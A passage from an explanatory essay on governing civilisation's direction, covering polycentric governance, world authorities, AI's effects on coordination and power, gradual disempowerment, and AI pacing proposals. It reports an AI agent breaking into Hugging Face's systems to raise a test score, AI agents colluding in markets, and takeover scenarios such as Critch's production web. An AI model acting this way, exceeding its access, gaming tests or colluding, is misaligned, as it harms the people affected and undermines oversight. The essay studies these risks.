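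*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by the same interviewer, argues that the prediction about innovation is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. It points out that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, said his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and laboratories have made innovation depend less on the number of people. Hanson accepts that machines might also do more of the innovating. The essay also describes his position as somewhat circular, because he blames our troubles on a lack of natural selection but wants to save parts of our culture that selection would remove.

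The claim that the world has one culture is also doubtful. In the World Values Survey, countries have moved apart on matters such as divorce and obedience, the sort of customs Hanson has in mind. He could answer that the survey covers ordinary people, not elites. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as Iran, Brazil and South Korea, which fits his view. But schooling, city life and contraception have spread to all three, and could explain the fall without a shared elite.

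Even if Hanson is right about the cause, the old system was a terrible way to correct mistakes because it relied on letting people starve. He admits that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, and that splitting the world into isolated groups would slow innovation. In Scheidel's account, Europe benefited because ideas crossed its borders easily, whereas Hanson thinks cultures need borders that customs do not cross. A world designed to fit one account might therefore not fit the other.

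### Many centres

Some people reject the choice between a single authority and a collection of rivals. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied the Swiss cow pastures, favoured polycentric governance, in which many bodies of different sizes make their own decisions but take account of one another, copy what works and have ways to settle disputes. Those ways of settling disputes distinguish it from fragmentation.

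Ostrom's early evidence came from American police. In the 1970s many reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found that the small and medium-sized ones generally did at least as well as the large ones. But a large crime laboratory could serve many departments more cheaply. She concluded that the best size depends on the task, and that a region can have small bodies for some tasks and large ones for others.

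In 2009 Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in a paper for the World Bank. She argued that cities, regions and firms should not wait for a global treaty, because they could cut emissions now, gain local benefits such as cleaner air, and learn which policies work. She also listed problems with this approach, including factories moving to places with weaker rules.

Polycentric governance depends on partial success being worthwhile. This holds for carbon dioxide, since if ninety out of a hundred regions with equal emissions halve theirs, the total falls by 45%. But if ninety laboratories out of a hundred guard a deadly virus properly, the other ten can still release it. Polycentric governance also depends on governing bodies being able to see what the others are doing and caring about their reputations, which is more likely among neighbours than among rival armies.

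### An authority for catastrophes only

Another possibility is to leave almost everything to separate governments and give one authority the power to prevent a short list of disasters. The United States proposed something like this in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could have vetoed punishment for cheating. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first and would not surrender its veto, so the plan failed.

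A weaker form of world authority exists for chemical weapons. By 2023 international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. But investigators concluded that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. The inspectors could report this but had no power to stop it.

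A world authority could enforce its rules only if it were stronger than any state it might have to confront, including the United States and China. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice in daily life. He still counts it as a singleton, meaning a single highest authority, because nobody could resist it if it chose to do more. So a minimal authority is either too weak to restrain the strongest states or so strong that it stays minimal only if something restrains it. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how to weigh the need for enforcement against the danger that a tyrant will capture the authority.

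Dividing the authority's powers would help a little. Suppose three separate bodies must all agree before it uses force, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control. If these chances are independent, the chance that a tyrant controls all three is one in a thousand. But if each body also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to act in an emergency, the authority will fail to act in about 27% of emergencies. Someone must also decide what belongs on the list of catastrophes, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could try to have their activities added.

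It might be possible to shorten the list instead. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, argues that a problem can be too big for one nation without requiring a world government. The Montreal Protocol is a good example. Technology could also help. The discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about the conflict between liberty and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, includes the suggestion that very good vaccines or protective equipment could replace mass surveillance. If they could reliably stop an engineered virus, an authority would have much less reason to watch every laboratory.

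## Does AI make civilisation easier or harder to steer?

Artificial intelligence could help people see dangers sooner and reach agreements that now seem impossible. It could also speed up competition that nobody controls and make institutions less dependent on the people they are supposed to serve. *On the emergence of history's reins*, the essay about the choice transition, lists six ways AI matters for steering. AI could improve foresight, improve coordination, do some of the steering itself, concentrate power, strengthen forces that nobody chose, and make everything happen faster. Some of these effects could make civilisation easier to steer while giving most people less say in where it goes.

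### Foresight

People often steer badly because they don't know what their actions will lead to. AI that could predict the effects of a tax or a treaty would help, if people could tell when to trust it. They can soon check a forecaster's record on questions about next month, but they would have to wait fifty years to check a fifty-year forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI may do less for long-range foresight than it has for mathematics.

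AI also makes the future harder to predict. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that "superhuman AI researchers" would arrive before 2029. This roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones working without AI. By November, everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They had changed their minds after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. If AI speeds up change more than it improves foresight, people will have less time to react to what they foresee.

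### Negotiators, inspectors and guarantors

Negotiation takes time, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 possible pairs. The essay suggests that AI assistants could hold far more negotiations than diplomats can, and bring draft agreements back for people to approve.

AI might also help when negotiators keep their limits secret. Suppose one country would sell fishing rights for as little as £60 million, and another would pay up to £80 million. Any price in between would benefit both, but if the seller demands £90 million and the buyer offers £50 million, the talks may fail. Two AI agents could learn the real figures and settle on £70 million, and their owners could then delete the agents so that nothing leaked.

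But the seller could lie to its own agent and say it needed £79 million. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both sides can lie about such figures and either can walk away, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. AI agents could get around this only if they could check what their owners told them, perhaps by reading internal documents.

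Inspection is a more promising use of AI. A human inspector who tours a weapons laboratory may learn things its owners want to hide, whereas an AI inspector could be limited to reporting whether the laboratory had kept to the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001 partly to protect commercial and defence secrets. Two rivals could even build an AI system together and give it the power to carry out their agreement. However, they would have to trust whoever trained it, and they would have created something like a small singleton if neither could switch it off.

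Most of this is still a proposal, but some evidence exists on AI as a mediator. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions and an AI system drafted statements they might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, participants didn't have to give up anything valuable or keep a promise afterwards.

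AI systems may also coordinate at other people's expense. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market among themselves without being told to. A company that bought AI negotiators to get better deals could therefore become part of a cartel without intending to.

### Who would be steering?

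So far, only people and groups of people have steered anything large. The essay points out that AI systems could take control of some or all of the future, whether or not anyone intended it. It also describes blended agents, such as a government that uses AI for planning and people for some of the judgements. Such a government might meet Christian List's conditions for group agency better than today's governments do, because a single AI system could keep information and plans consistent across every ministry.

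If ministers relied on AI recommendations, it would be less clear who was steering. A minister who receives 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate does not show that the AI is in charge, since its recommendations may match what the minister wants. A better test is whether the minister can reject a recommendation and get a workable alternative. If so, the minister is still steering. If every alternative would cause chaos because no person understands the system, the minister has at most a veto.

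### Power in fewer hands

AI could concentrate power in several ways. Elites who no longer need workers have less reason to share power with them. A company or country with a lead in AI might use it to get further ahead. A ruler could use AI to manage a large country in detail without relying on deputies who might be disloyal. Less obviously, AI may become so good at finding out what voters want that they willingly give their leaders more power.

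Leaders have often depended on the loyalty of their subordinates. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A machine built to obey would not refuse such an order. Concentrated power would make coordination simpler, but whoever held it would still need foresight, which the Chinese officials who set grain quotas in the 1950s lacked.

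### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of civilisation without a tyrant or an AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for this in six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
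3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI will also be better at pursuing whatever these systems already reward, including things that harm people.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money can buy political influence and governments can shape culture.
6. People may end up unable to influence events or command resources, perhaps even the resources they need to survive.

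Most of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people buy 70 of them. If machines increase production to 1,000 and people buy 140, people are twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if machine-run firms outbid people for land and energy.

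States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and can therefore give them less attention. Culture has needed people too, because a custom that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can keep a cultural pattern going without human followers. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an erratic personality that called itself Sydney. Later models were trained on news reports about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

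Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would have to rely even more on the state continuing to serve them. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from losing influence, and that a country that limits AI may fall behind others that don't.

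The comparison with oil states is weaker evidence than it looks. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state comes to depend less on its people. But Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so we can't infer from it how a state that needs nobody would behave. Pensioners may be a better test. Most no longer work and none serve as soldiers, yet governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from rules made for a society of workers, most of whom expect to retire.

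Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to their society, and those who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise and resist. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could set off a major social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

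This objection is right about the missing feedback, but resistance may come too late. A general strike can stop a country only while it needs its workers. Jedlička's point is therefore most reassuring if people react early. They are less likely to do so in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because their living standards could keep rising while their influence falls.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story of the same kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start using software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They replace their remaining staff, with generous retirement packages.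 Goods become so cheap that it is hard to show in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people realise that the companies are not preserving what humans need to live, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. In the end, the companies use up or destroy resources such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. Governments that strictly regulate the companies lose business to more lenient ones. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Reforming one company would therefore not be enough. Critch recommends building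 AI systems that care about human survival and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

A company's AI might destroy the air that its own shareholders breathe even if it is obedient. One objection is that an AI that did what the shareholders wanted would warn them and spend some of the company's profits on keeping them alive, so the story is really about ordinary disobedient machines. But suppose a board notices that its AI manager loses deals whenever it stops to consult the board, so the board tells it to consult less. Every other board does the same, and all of them wish the others would stop. The boards have failed to coordinate, even though each AI is following instructions.

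Keeping people alive would also be cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income. But their survival would depend on keeping a claim on that 1%, because people can starve in a society that could easily feed them, as they did in Bengal in 1943.

The story also assumes that AI's ability to produce things improves much faster than its ability to make agreements. If AI negotiators and inspectors worked well, the boards could use them to agree on a slower pace. There is little evidence about which ability will improve faster. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which groups of AI agents developed strong collective biases that no individual agent had, so checking each system separately may not be enough. But the agents were nearly identical and chose between only two conventions, a much simpler situation than a world economy.

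### How much time is there?

Automated research could shorten the time people have to respond to any of these changes. The essay warns that the world could go quickly from nobody being able to steer it to somebody being able to, leaving others little time to adjust. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one of the most alarming forecasts, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

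Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Electric motors, for example, were available in the 1880s, but most factories needed about forty years to reorganise around them. If AI spreads in a similar way, voters and regulators will have many chances to influence how people use it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

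They are probably right about hospitals and schools, which cannot simply replace their staff with software. It is less clear that slow institutions protect people from dangers that exist whether or not those institutions adopt AI. A hospital that has never used AI can still suffer an AI-assisted cyber-attack. Competition may also push slow organisations to hurry, as in Critch's story.

### A six-week delay

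In the second half of 2026, some people building AI tried to slow its development. That summer, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of several companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of AI development.

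On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict text. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and could extend the delay if there was too little progress by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

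Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller effect, with the AI Futures Project estimating that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Its model treats AI development as a loop in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. The forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches a certain level with and without the policy. The result varies a lot with uncertain assumptions, so they report the median.

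The crucial assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If it does, a six-week delay might set progress back by only a few days. For example, if the new AI model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be larger if progress depended mainly on big pretraining runs. Lifland thinks the quantitative model slightly underestimates the delay.

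The same model gives longer delays for another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a new, more capable AI model to help develop later ones. Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
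| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect than a single pause because it applies again to each new model. These figures assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also found modest effects. They calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They attribute this to research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results aren't independent confirmation.

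Counting days also misses part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. In Renate Mayntz's terms, Anthropic had a goal and an instrument, and the target responded because it was Anthropic's own training, but Anthropic had no such instrument for the rest of the industry.

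In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms and society, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. The delay is some evidence against this view, since a company in a close race does not give up six weeks of training without a reason. But it is weak evidence if the delay sets the company's progress back by only a few days.

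### From one company to all of them

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a less careful rival. After Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The companies would therefore need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that they use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. They could agree on limits and cross each one only once they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

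On 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss figures, which companies rarely share. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its model more capable. Loss is also harder to check than the number of cows on Törbel's pasture, because an AI company would have to let someone inspect its figures.

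Even perfect cooperation between American companies might not be enough. Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, supports pacing but accepts that it gives some group a way to choose part of the world's path, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

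Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a Swift Centre panel of professional forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would add a year or more to the wait for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

Governments have so far agreed on very little. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for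 managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

A weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one, as the Vienna convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol. But the United States, which made more CFCs than any other country, took part in both, and the ozone layer was changing slowly enough to allow for the delay between them. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, superhuman AI researchers could arrive before the framework is in place.
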